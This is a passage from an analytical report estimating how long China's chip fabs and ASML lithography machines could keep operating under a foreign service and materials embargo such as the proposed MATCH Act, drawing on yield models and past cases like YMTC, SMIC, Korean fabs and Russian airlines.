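CNAS's two articles conflict somewhat on how much of the maintenance Chinese engineers can do. The December article says that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, while the April commentary warns that Chinese engineers are building up expertise from the sale and servicing of imported machines. Both could be true if the engineers have learned the routine work but not the most difficult repairs. A service ban would do less damage the more they have learned.

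Even excellent engineers would find it harder to keep the machines running without ASML. They could lose access to its diagnostic software, and they would have nobody at headquarters to consult about an unfamiliar fault. They might also have to learn to repair modules that field engineers normally send back unopened, and could ruin a few in the process.

ChinaTalk thinks that parts would be a greater problem than labour, but that nobody knows how it would turn out. Its main example is lasers, most of which come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The article finds the MATCH Act too vague to tell whether either company could keep delivering them. The act's March draft seems clearer. It would bar China's advanced fabs from receiving any item that US export law can cover, including foreign goods with any amount of controlled American content. Lasers would almost certainly be covered.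 ChinaTalk also expects the US administration to do only the minimum to enforce the act, which is a more convincing reason for doubt.

A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply the lasers instead, but ChinaTalk gives no figures for their quality or for how many the company can make. To supply 300 busy immersion machines, it would need to make about 300 laser chambers a year, one for each machine.

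Chinese lasers could be useful even if they were weaker than Cymer's. A machine with a weaker laser can move the wafer more slowly, so that each part still gets enough light. At 275 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 13 seconds, including roughly five seconds of light. With half the laser power, the wafer would need ten seconds of light, and output would fall by 27 percent, to about 200 wafers an hour. This assumes that the light would be as stable as Cymer's and have as narrow a range of wavelengths. An unstable laser would do more harm, because it would blur the pattern.

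Unauthorised suppliers could provide some of the other parts. ChinaTalk says they are common in the industry and often work from leaked designs. Chinese fabs have already used such parts to upgrade their ASML machines. But a fab can choose which parts to upgrade, while an embargoed fab would have to replace whatever broke. A cable or a pump is much easier to copy than a position sensor that has to be accurate to less than a nanometre.

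Software could be an obstacle too. In December 2024, the United States restricted licences for software that adapts older DUV machines for multipatterning. The American Enterprise Institute thinks this is a real hindrance but will not stop China, because the country has many machines to work on and a strong software industry.

### Machines that drift out of tolerance

If a lithography machine's calibration drifts, it can keep printing wafers, but the patterns may no longer line up well enough for advanced chips to work. Uptime alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a fab is coping without the maker.

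A simple model shows how sensitive advanced chips are to drift. Suppose that a die works only if every critical exposure lands within a distance T of its target. The alignment errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ (a measure of their typical size). If p is the chance that one exposure lands within T, and the die needs n such exposures, the share of dies with every exposure in place is

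pⁿ.

For the dozen or so multipatterned layers of a 7-nanometre chip, n is between 24 and 48. The table uses 40 for this chip and ten for a simpler one.

| Typical error (σ) | Exposures within tolerance | Good dies with 40 exposures | Good dies with 10 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/3 | 99.7% | 90% | 97% |
| T/2.5 (20% larger) | 98.8% | 61% | 88% |
| T/2 (50% larger) | 95.4% | 16% | 63% |

If the typical error grows by half, the machine loses more than four-fifths of its good advanced dies, even if it never breaks down. The simpler chip's yield would be higher than the table suggests, because older processes also tolerate larger errors. With twice the tolerance, it would lose almost no good dies in any of these cases. A fab could therefore move drifting machines to simpler products and keep its most accurate ones for AI chips.

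The model is too pessimistic in other ways. Fabs measure alignment after printing a layer, and if it is bad they can strip the photoresist and print the layer again before etching makes the error permanent. Drift would therefore waste machine time before it ruined many wafers. Engineers can also correct a steady offset by recalibrating the machine, though random errors from a worn stage or sensor are much harder to remove. Both remedies depend on accurate measuring machines, most of which are foreign and also need maintenance.

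In practice, uptime, speed and yield would probably all decline together. Suppose that after some time without ASML, uptime falls from 90 to 75 percent and the machines run at 65 percent of their rated speed instead of 70. Defects rise from 0.14 to 0.20 per square centimetre. For the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres, the earlier yield formula then gives 45 percent instead of 57. Compared with before, the output of good dies would be

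(0.75 × 0.65 × 0.45) / (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.57) ≈ 0.61.

The fab would lose 39 percent of its output, even though none of the three measures would fall by much more than a fifth. But this loss would barely affect the number of AI chips China can make today, because memory is the tighter limit. Under the earlier assumptions, the 90 immersion machines bought in 2024 could still print the logic for about 43 million chips a year.

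### Running some machines on parts from others

Cannibalisation could extend the runway much further, because China has far more immersion machines than its AI chips require. Suppose that no laser chambers could enter the country and nobody inside it could make them. A fleet of 300 machines, with chambers that are half worn out on average, would have enough life left for 150 machine-years at a busy pace. It could use them up in any of these ways:

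| Machines kept running | How long the installed chambers last |
|---|---|
| 300 | 6 months |
| 100 | 18 months |
| 30 | 5 years |
| 10 | 15 years |

If China had stored one new spare chamber for each machine, the total would rise to 450 machine-years. That would be enough to run the whole fleet for 18 months or 30 machines for 15 years, though other parts would probably fail first.

CNAS's estimate of a year could be about right for the whole fleet under heavy use with no new lasers, but far too short for the machines that make AI chips. Those chips need only a small part of the fleet, and even 30 machines would be a tenth of it. The fabs would have to give up most of their other products, which a government might accept in a crisis, though probably not for many years.

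Lasers are well suited to this kind of swapping, since they are separate from the rest of the machine and wear out mainly through use. A lens or stage is harder to move, because engineers would have to recalibrate the machine around it, perhaps with software they no longer had. Parts also differ between models. Seals and hoses can deteriorate even in an idle machine, so a donor's parts would not last forever. If a component tended to fail at the same age in every machine, it would be worn in most donors too. The table is therefore a guide to how much a country gains by running fewer machines, and its longer times are upper limits.

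### The MATCH Act

The United States already bars its own firms from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, and the MATCH Act would extend the ban to ASML and Tokyo Electron. Members of Congress introduced the bill in both chambers in April 2026. As of 5 December it was not law but was close to passing in a weaker form.

The March draft from the US House of Representatives would block sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. It would also stop allied firms from supplying or servicing any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, or any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or the memory maker YMTC has ever owned or controlled. Chinese toolmakers and many of these companies' partners would face the same restrictions. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt.

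The draft would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, and officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If allies didn't act in time, the US government would have to impose its own controls through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's machines contain enough of that technology for the rule to apply. A company that defied the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

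This delay would let fabs keep their machines running longer. If ASML services each machine every six months, about four-fifths of the machines would be due for a visit during the 150 days, and all of them if officials granted the extension. Fabs could also bring the remaining visits forward and order extra lasers. The draft would require officials who wanted an extension to certify that it served national security despite the risk of stockpiling. Under the March draft, the Act would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes it as nearly permanent once passed. A fab that could keep its best machines running for those five years might then get its suppliers back.

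The Dutch government objects that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. It formally rejected the proposal in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at stake at up to $9 billion.

Other European politicians have since objected. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". He also planned to raise it with President Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

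ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the Act would speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML wants to keep its Chinese customers, but the argument is reasonable, because Chinese fabs would have more reason to buy and improve domestic machines if they could no longer get help with imported ones. CNAS replies that China has been trying to replace foreign chip technology for over a decade and would continue whatever the United States did. That is a better argument that China would keep trying than that the Act wouldn't speed it up.

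Allied resistance matters for the runway because a ban that allies dislike might not last. According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan dropped the sanctions a few months later. The MATCH Act is less likely to collapse this way, according to ChinaTalk, because the United States has been negotiating over chip tools for years and the Dutch and Japanese governments already tolerate some American enforcement against smuggling. The pipeline also seemed vital to Europe's energy security, whereas a ban on chip tools would mainly hurt a few companies.

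China might also retaliate. In April its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawful and harmful to its interests. In July Beijing denounced a move to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

That move has nearly succeeded. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them in the defence bill, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could press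 for changes.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators kept the 150-day period but softened the rules on servicing. ASML would need an American licence to service restricted machines in China. The March draft also used licences, but officials would have had to refuse every application, which amounted to an outright ban. Under the new wording they could approve some, so the effect on China's machines would depend on which repairs and parts they allowed.

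## What happened to fabs that lost foreign service

No large advanced fab has lost all its foreign service, so nobody has tested the estimate that China's DUV machines would degrade badly within a year. Governments have stopped only some suppliers from helping some fabs. A new Chinese memory fab that lost its American suppliers in 2018 missed its schedule for volume production. Established fabs that lost American service in 2022 kept running and later expanded, but they still had Dutch and Japanese engineers on site. Russian airlines lost more foreign help than any of these fabs when Airbus and Boeing withdrew in 2022, and they kept flying by stripping some aircraft for parts and smuggling in others.

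### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

In October 2018 the United States added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company building a DRAM fab in south-eastern China, to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply organisations on the list. American prosecutors accused Jinhua of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron. According to McGuire, Jinhua was the first Chinese chipmaker to face restrictions on buying American chipmaking machines.

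Jinhua's fab was not yet in volume production when the American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, within days of the announcement. The company was still installing and adjusting machines. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing the production process for Jinhua, suspended its work too. Jinhua kept the building and the machines already delivered, but did not start volume production in early 2019 as planned. McGuire writes that the company "nearly went out of business". An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but it never became a major memory producer.

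The fab clearly failed to start on time, but it is less clear why. UMC's departure might have been enough to cause the delay by itself, since Jinhua had no proven process of its own. Jinhua also publishes very little, so there is no good record of what its remaining engineers managed to do with the machines.

Jinhua is a better guide to machines not yet in production than to a fab that already works. A new production line needs settings for hundreds of steps, and engineers must adjust each machine until the whole sequence produces good chips. The toolmakers' staff know from other customers which settings are likely to work. An established fab already has its settings and mainly has to keep its machines close to them.

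In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, said Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment and spare parts they had bought. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that many of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed. If the makers left before installing them, the machines China bought early might add much less capacity than their number suggests. But Jinhua's failure probably exaggerates the difficulty, because Chinese engineers have much more experience now than in 2018.

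### SMIC after October 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned the servicing of China's advanced fabs, which McGuire says ended both on-site and remote maintenance by American firms. The firms also gave up work beyond repair. According to CSIS, toolmakers had helped Chinese customers plan fabs, install machines and solve production problems, and had sometimes developed advanced processes for them under contract.

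The Dutch and Japanese toolmakers mostly stayed. McGuire says that with their machines and maintenance, SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, kept operating, added capacity and improved its yields. McGuire gives no figures, and had a motive to give allied engineers much of the credit because he was arguing that allies should stop servicing these fabs. SMIC's own staff and unauthorised parts suppliers may have contributed just as much.

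SMIC's products at least show that its advanced lines kept running. In August 2023, ten months after the ban, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC has since introduced its newer N+3 process. Estimates of its advanced output differ widely, but they all indicate that China is trying to expand production rather than just preserve it.

SMIC's total output is weaker evidence of the ban's effect, because most of its fabs make older chips. As of November 2024, American firms could still legally support production of those chips in China, according to CSIS. A high utilisation rate for the whole company could therefore hide problems on the few lines that lost American service.

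SMIC also had time to prepare. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, nearly two years before the servicing ban, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found that officials kept granting licences to sell it chipmaking equipment. SMIC could use that time to buy American machines and spares, and to learn from the engineers who came with them.

The controls may have slowed SMIC's progress more than they reduced its production. McGuire estimates that Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. Losing American engineers could have contributed to the wider gap, but the lack of EUV machines and of the best new etching and deposition machines probably mattered more.

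### YMTC after October 2022

The clearest production figures come from YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. YMTC lost American service in October 2022, and the United States put it on the Entity List that December. *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격* (임, 2026) reports that its first two fabs used 97.9 percent of their capacity in 2025 and 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Together they can make about 200,000 wafers a month, so more than three years after the American engineers left, they were making roughly 196,000 a month.

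About 80 percent of the machines in those two fabs are foreign, and many must be American, since American firms supply much of the world's etching, deposition and measuring equipment. If many of these machines had been failing, YMTC could hardly have kept up this output. Every wafer has to pass through each type of machine, so if one type had no spare capacity and its uptime fell from 90 to 60 percent, the fab would lose a third of its output.

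A company can report high utilisation even after losing machines, because writing them off reduces the capacity against which utilisation is measured. But YMTC's capacity has grown. Reuters also gives 200,000 wafers a month for the two fabs, probably about twice what YMTC had when the ban began and the second fab was only starting up. YMTC therefore seems to have filled a new fab without American engineers, which Jinhua could not do. Having a working process in its first fab to copy must have made this much easier.

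These are outside estimates, because YMTC is not listed on a stock exchange and doesn't have to publish its results. As a separate check, 임 reports that YMTC had 14 percent of the world's NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, passing Japan's Kioxia to take third place for the first time.

This recovery followed a setback. In a paper using information up to late 2024, CSIS wrote that American controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND manufacturing, though it was unsure how long this would last. The reversal probably had more to do with machines YMTC could not buy than with machines it could not maintain. Still, YMTC took a few years to recover, even with Dutch and Japanese help.

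In 2019, about three years before the servicing ban, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites.

Since then YMTC has drawn on several sources of machines and parts. CSIS reports that Chinese chipmakers built up stocks of foreign equipment and spares. YMTC has also worked more closely with Chinese suppliers. *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that 17 companies signed equipment, materials and components projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near its fabs. DIGITIMES also names AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, among YMTC's closest partners.

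Some American equipment may also have kept arriving. McGuire says YMTC's network of subsidiaries helps it obtain restricted machines, and that one subsidiary, XMC, faces looser licensing than its parent. YMTC was also among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but that period includes the nine months before the ban, so this doesn't prove that American firms kept supplying it afterwards. Still, it would be wrong to assume that YMTC has run for four years with no new American parts.

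Its success is also better evidence about doing without American etching and deposition machines than about doing without ASML. NAND makers fit in more memory mainly by stacking layers and etching very deep holes through them, so they need less of the fine lithography that a 7-nanometre AI chip requires. When the American firms left, Tokyo Electron's engineers still knew how to handle many of the same processes, but no other foreign company could offer comparable experience with ASML's scanners if ASML left.

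### Chinese machines enter through new fabs

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share quickly since 2022, but mostly in new fabs. CSIS calculates that they supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment, by value, that fabs in China bought in 2023, though another estimate was 15 percent. According to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang 2026), they supplied about 35 percent of the tools installed at fabs in China by 2025, up from about 25 percent in 2024. The purchase and installation figures may not be fully comparable, but the Chinese share has clearly risen.

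Part of the push comes from the government. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* describes an unwritten rule that new fabs should get at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. It reports that YMTC's third fab, due to start late in 2026, passes that level and that the company plans 60 to 70 percent for its fourth.

Older fabs change much more slowly. Replacing machines in a working fab is expensive and can lower its yield, as 임 explains, whereas engineers can design a new fab around Chinese machines from the beginning. YMTC's third fab should reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If machine numbers are proportional to capacity and half of the new fab's machines are Chinese, the share across all three fabs would be

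(200,000 × 20% + 50,000 × 50%) / 250,000 = 26%.

Nearly three-quarters of YMTC's machines would still be foreign five years after it lost American service. Chinese toolmakers could therefore help an embargoed country add capacity, but its existing capacity would still depend on spare parts and repairs for foreign machines.

### Korean plants that nearly lost their permission

Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants came close to losing legal access to American tools and parts but never did. TrendForce expected these plants to produce 30 to 35 percent of Samsung's NAND in 2025, along with 35 to 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM and 40 to 45 percent of its NAND.

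The United States temporarily exempted these plants from its 2022 controls, then in 2023 gave them standing permission to import most American equipment without individual licences. It withdrew that permission in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them.

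The companies had 120 days to obtain licences. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), came out on 2 September, so the old permission was due to end on 31 December. On 30 December, Reuters' *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had received annual licences. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reported that TSMC had also received one for its Nanjing plant.

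Companies and analysts expected fabs without easy access to run into trouble over months or years, not to stop suddenly. SK Hynix had faced the same question in October 2022. The Independent quotes Noh, an SK Hynix executive, as saying that needing a licence for every tool could make the Chinese fabs hard to operate "at a much earlier point than the late 2020s". In a very extreme situation, the company might sell the fabs or their equipment, or move the machines to South Korea.

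In 2025 the Korea Economic Daily, cited by TrendForce, expected Samsung and SK hynix to wait three to nine months for routine maintenance equipment. American officials estimated that the licensing change could create more than 1,000 extra licence applications a year. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) quotes an industry source who said that new machines take months to stabilise even without licensing delays. Tom's Hardware predicted that the plants would lose their appeal to their owners within several years as they fell behind fabs in South Korea, and would be hard to keep running in the long term without American spare parts.

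These forecasts are a little more optimistic than the one-year estimate for ASML's machines, but most of them concern milder disruptions, such as slow licensing or the loss of American supplies alone. Samsung and SK Hynix also run similar machines in South Korea, so their own specialists could help their Chinese plants with unfamiliar faults, while SMIC and YMTC have no sister fabs abroad. But the Korean companies wanted to keep their exemption, which gave them a reason to stress the harm of losing it.

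The annual licences create a smaller problem. According to TrendForce, companies have to tell American officials in advance which types of equipment they will need and how many, but breakdowns are hard to predict. Suppose a fab expects ten random failures of some part in a year. If it lists ten replacements, it has a 42 percent chance of needing more. Listing 15 would cut that chance to about 5 percent, but officials might suspect the fab of stockpiling.

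So far the system seems to work. 임 reported in November 2026 that equipment for the existing Korean plants was arriving normally. The licences for 2027 were still under negotiation (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

The United States has been stricter about expansion. It held up a licence for equipment that SK Hynix wanted for an empty cleanroom at its NAND plant in Dalian, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had made a planned $45 billion investment in New York conditional on that approval. It dropped the plan in early December, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

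Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 as access becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Wang describes this as upgrading existing lines, which seems to conflict with the American refusal to license upgrades. The companies may be buying machines that the American rules don't cover, or replacing old machines with somewhat better ones.

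### Russian airlines since 2022

Russian airlines lost far more official support than any large fab has. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the United States banned sales of aircraft and their parts to Russia. Within days, Airbus and Boeing stopped providing parts, maintenance and technical advice. The airlines still had their own mechanics and most of their aircraft, including more than 400 that belonged to foreign leasing companies.

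Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022, 105 million in 2023 and 112 million in 2024, according to official figures. The fall in 2022 is a poor measure of mechanical trouble, because Russia closed airports near Ukraine and many countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines. Three years without the manufacturers' support did not visibly reduce the number of people the fleet could carry, although some of those passengers flew on Russian-built aircraft.

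Russian airlines kept flying partly by stripping parts from other aircraft. By August 2022, Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, was taking parts from several planes, including a nearly new Airbus A350. In its plan, the government assumed that airlines would strip enough aircraft to keep two-thirds of the foreign fleet flying until the end of 2025. Airlines also bought parts through intermediaries in other countries. Customs records show that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts reached Russia between May 2022 and June 2023.

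The newest aircraft gave the most trouble. By late 2024, about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo aircraft were out of service, mainly because of their engines. One of the engine types, from the American company Pratt & Whitney, had a manufacturing defect that grounded planes around the world. Russian airlines, unlike others, could not send their engines to authorised workshops. Older engines were easier to maintain because many more workshops can service them and more used parts are for sale.

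The safety record is less clear. Several counts of technical incidents rose after 2022, but they use different definitions. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines A320 with a hydraulic fault ran low on fuel and landed in a field in Siberia. Everyone survived, and the airline later decided to dismantle the plane for parts. The crew's decision to fly on to another airport contributed, so the incident isn't clear evidence of poor maintenance.

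If China applied Russia's plan to its immersion machines, it would give up 100 of about 300 to keep the other 200 working for nearly four years. Those 200 would provide far more lithography capacity than China's AI chips need. But aircraft are much easier to support without the maker. More than 20,000 Airbus and Boeing airliners fly outside Russia, which creates a large trade in used and independently made parts. ASML sold only about 465 immersion machines worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and missing scanner parts would be easier to trace than missing aircraft parts.

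Airlines and fabs also tolerate faults differently. An airliner with worn parts can carry as many passengers as before while those parts are within safety limits, and a cautious airline grounds it when they are not. A lithography machine that has drifted out of alignment can ruin advanced chips long before it stops working. But a fab can take risks with old parts that would be unacceptable on an aircraft, because a failure would ruin wafers rather than kill people.

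### Why the outcomes differed

How a fab fared after losing foreign service seems to depend most on whether its equipment was already working well, how much warning the owner had, and whether the owner could still get help elsewhere.

| Case | State of the equipment | Warning | Remaining help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Still starting up | Almost none | Own staff, without a proven process |
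| SMIC's advanced lines, 2022 | In production | Nearly two years | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers |
| YMTC, 2022 | One fab in production, one starting up | About three years | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, Chinese suppliers |
| Korean plants, 2025 | In production | 120 days | American suppliers, under licence |
| Russian airlines, 2022 | In service | Days to weeks | Own mechanics, intermediaries |

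There are too few cases to separate the effects of these conditions. Jinhua was worst off on all of them, so any one could explain its failure. Warning does not seem to have been essential for the airlines, which had very little, but they could replace much of the official supply through the world market. A fab that relies on a few specialist suppliers would find that harder and would need a larger stockpile.

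The harm to a fab probably grows faster than the number of suppliers that leave. If engineers from either of two toolmakers can solve a given problem, the fab loses little when the first company leaves, but it loses all outside help with that problem when the second does. Chinese fabs coped without three of the five big toolmakers, but losing the other two could still do more than moderate harm.

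China's established fabs would enter a wider ban with working processes, large stocks of parts and four years' experience of operating without American engineers, so a collapse like Jinhua's is unlikely there. McGuire, who supports a ban, predicts only that China's advanced production "would likely" degrade under one, and thinks China may otherwise keep its 7-nanometre lines running for the foreseeable future.

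If American officials licensed ASML to do routine repairs under the softened MATCH Act, SMIC would be in a similar position to the Korean plants, with enough parts to keep running but less freedom to expand. If they refused nearly every licence and Japan's toolmakers also had to leave, SMIC would become the first large advanced fab operator to lose all official foreign service.

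## Chemicals, gases and wear parts that production uses up

A fab has to stop when it runs out of photoresist, even if its machines still work, because every printed layer needs a fresh coat and engineers can't recover any from finished wafers. If an embargo covered materials, photoresist for immersion lithography would probably run out first, since it usually keeps for only about six to twelve months. Gases and machine parts generally keep longer. Since 2019, chipmakers have coped with sudden shortages of several materials by using less, recycling more and buying elsewhere.

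Running out of supplies also ruins unfinished wafers. A wafer can take three months or more to make, so a fab whose last photoresist expires after six months cannot finish any wafer it starts after about the third month.

### How long each material keeps

Photoresist spoils because its light-sensitive ingredients slowly break down and particles can form in the liquid. *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, a guide from the German supplier MicroChemicals, explains that narrow features then become harder to develop. A fab whose process tolerates some variation can use photoresist well past its expiry date. A fab with very little room for error, such as one running a 7-nanometre process, may have to adjust the exposure or developing time even before that date.

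Published shelf lives for photoresist range from three to 13 months. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, gives three to six months for high-end photoresist. Asia Times quotes a pseudonymous Chinese columnist who says six to 12 months. Among suppliers, MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021) gives 12 months from production for most products and six or nine for a few, and Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives 12 or 13 months for the company's own products. Neither supplier's list covers immersion photoresist, which may be more delicate.

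Sources may disagree partly because they count shelf life from different dates. MicroChemicals guarantees only three months of remaining life on delivery, because four or five months can pass between batches. A country building a stockpile would therefore want photoresist fresh from the factory. Refrigeration also helps. Shin-Etsu MicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) lists some versions of a related lithography material as lasting three or four months at room temperature but 12 months in a refrigerator. Some manufacturers also extend the shelf life of particular products, and an embargoed fab could test expired stock itself.

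Polishing slurry, a liquid containing tiny abrasive particles and used to flatten each layer of a chip, has a similar problem. Entegris, an American materials supplier, says handling can make the particles clump, which lowers yield. Alfa Chemistry's *High purity silica sol* lists a six-month shelf life for a liquid with the same kind of abrasive, though it isn't specifically a chipmaking product.

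Gases do not spoil, but helium is hard to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid a few degrees above absolute zero, and it has to reach the customer within about 45 days, before it warms up and escapes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. A country can store much more helium underground as a gas, as the United States did in Texas until it sold the storage system in 2024.

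Chamber parts keep for years, but a fab has to stock the right ones. In an etching machine, for example, a silicon ring surrounds the wafer, and the plasma that etches the wafer also wears away the ring. Each ring fits only certain machines, so a fab could have a large stock of rings and still lack the one it needs. Chinese firms could copy many such parts, since their shapes are fairly simple, but a poor copy can shed particles onto the wafers.

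The table gives typical figures. Those for wafers, parts, seals and pads are the roughest, because storage conditions and designs vary.

| Material | Use | Main supplying countries | How long it keeps | Usual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Records the printed pattern | Japan | 6–12 months | 1–2 months |
| Polishing slurry | Flattens layers | United States, Japan | About 6–12 months | Rarely disclosed |
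| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches and cleans | Japan, South Korea, China | About a year | 1–2 months |
| Neon | Fills most of a DUV laser chamber | China, Ukraine until 2022 | Indefinitely | About 2 months at large firms |
| Helium | Cools wafers, carries other gases, reveals leaks | United States, Qatar, Russia | About 45 days as a liquid | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Blank wafers | Base for the chips | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | A year or more if sealed | Often a few months |
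| Quartz and silicon parts | Line the chamber and surround the wafer | Japan, South Korea, United States, Germany | Many years | Rarely disclosed |
| Seals | Keep air out of vacuum chambers | United States, Japan | Ten years or more | Rarely disclosed |
| Polishing pads | Press slurry against the wafer | United States | A few years | Rarely disclosed |

### Calculating the runway

Let S be the stock of a material, measured in months of normal use, and d the share of normal use that domestic supply can cover. If the stock expires after L months, its runway T is

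T = min(S / (1 − d), L).

Suppose a country has a six-month stock of photoresist and its own suppliers cover 40 percent of its needs. The stock then has to cover only the other 60 percent, so it would last 6/0.6, or ten months. If the photoresist expires after six months, however, the stock lasts only six. The fabs would have used 3.6 months' worth by then and would have to throw away the other 2.4.

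They could avoid this waste if the domestic and imported photoresists were interchangeable. They would use only the imported stock for the first six months and store all the domestic output. They would then have 2.4 months' worth of newer photoresist, enough to cover the 60 percent gap for another four months, so the supply would last ten months after all.

Photoresists are seldom interchangeable, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* explains that manufacturers tune them with each customer for the process and often for the type and size of feature. One chip may need several formulas for different layers. If the domestic 40 percent consists entirely of photoresist for coarse layers, it does not extend the runway for the finest layers. The runway therefore has to be calculated separately for each grade, and the shortest one limits how long the fab can run.

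Cutting production makes a stock last longer, unless the stock expires first. At half the normal output, the same country would need only 10 percent of normal use from its stock, which would be enough for 60 months, but the photoresist would still expire after six. A stock of a gas like neon would last longer. Even on the lowest estimate of China's advanced wafer output, Huawei's Ascend 950s for 2026 take only about 11 percent of a year's wafers. If the advanced lines made only those chips, a two-month stock of neon could last about 18 months.

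Recycling reduces how much a fab has to buy. If a fab raises its helium recovery rate from 80 to 90 percent, it halves its purchases, so the same stock lasts twice as long. A fab that already recovers 90 percent has much less to gain.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019

On 4 July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used mainly in displays. AnandTech's *Supply of DRAM, NAND & Displays Could Be Disrupted* reported that reviews could take up to three months, while Korean companies usually held one to two months' stock. A three-month review could therefore have left some production lines idle for one or two months.

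According to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, Japan supplied 94 percent of Korea's imported fluorinated polyimide and 92 percent of its photoresist, but only 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. An industry source told The Elec that Samsung had its own warehouse in Korea, whereas SK Hynix bought supplies as it needed them and might have to shut down production lines. Both companies sent buyers to Japan.

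Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running after Japan imposed export controls. ETNews reported that they spent most of the first 100 days finding ways to save materials. Trade data suggest that the controls reduced supply less than the companies had feared. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, but exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide did not.

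Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest of the three to replace. It is a simple chemical, and the hard part is making it pure enough. Korean chipmakers already bought some from China, and the Korean company Soulbrain had expanded its high-purity production by early 2020. Photoresist would have been much harder to replace. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, one of the largest makers, told the Taipei Times (2019) that developing a new one takes up to two years.

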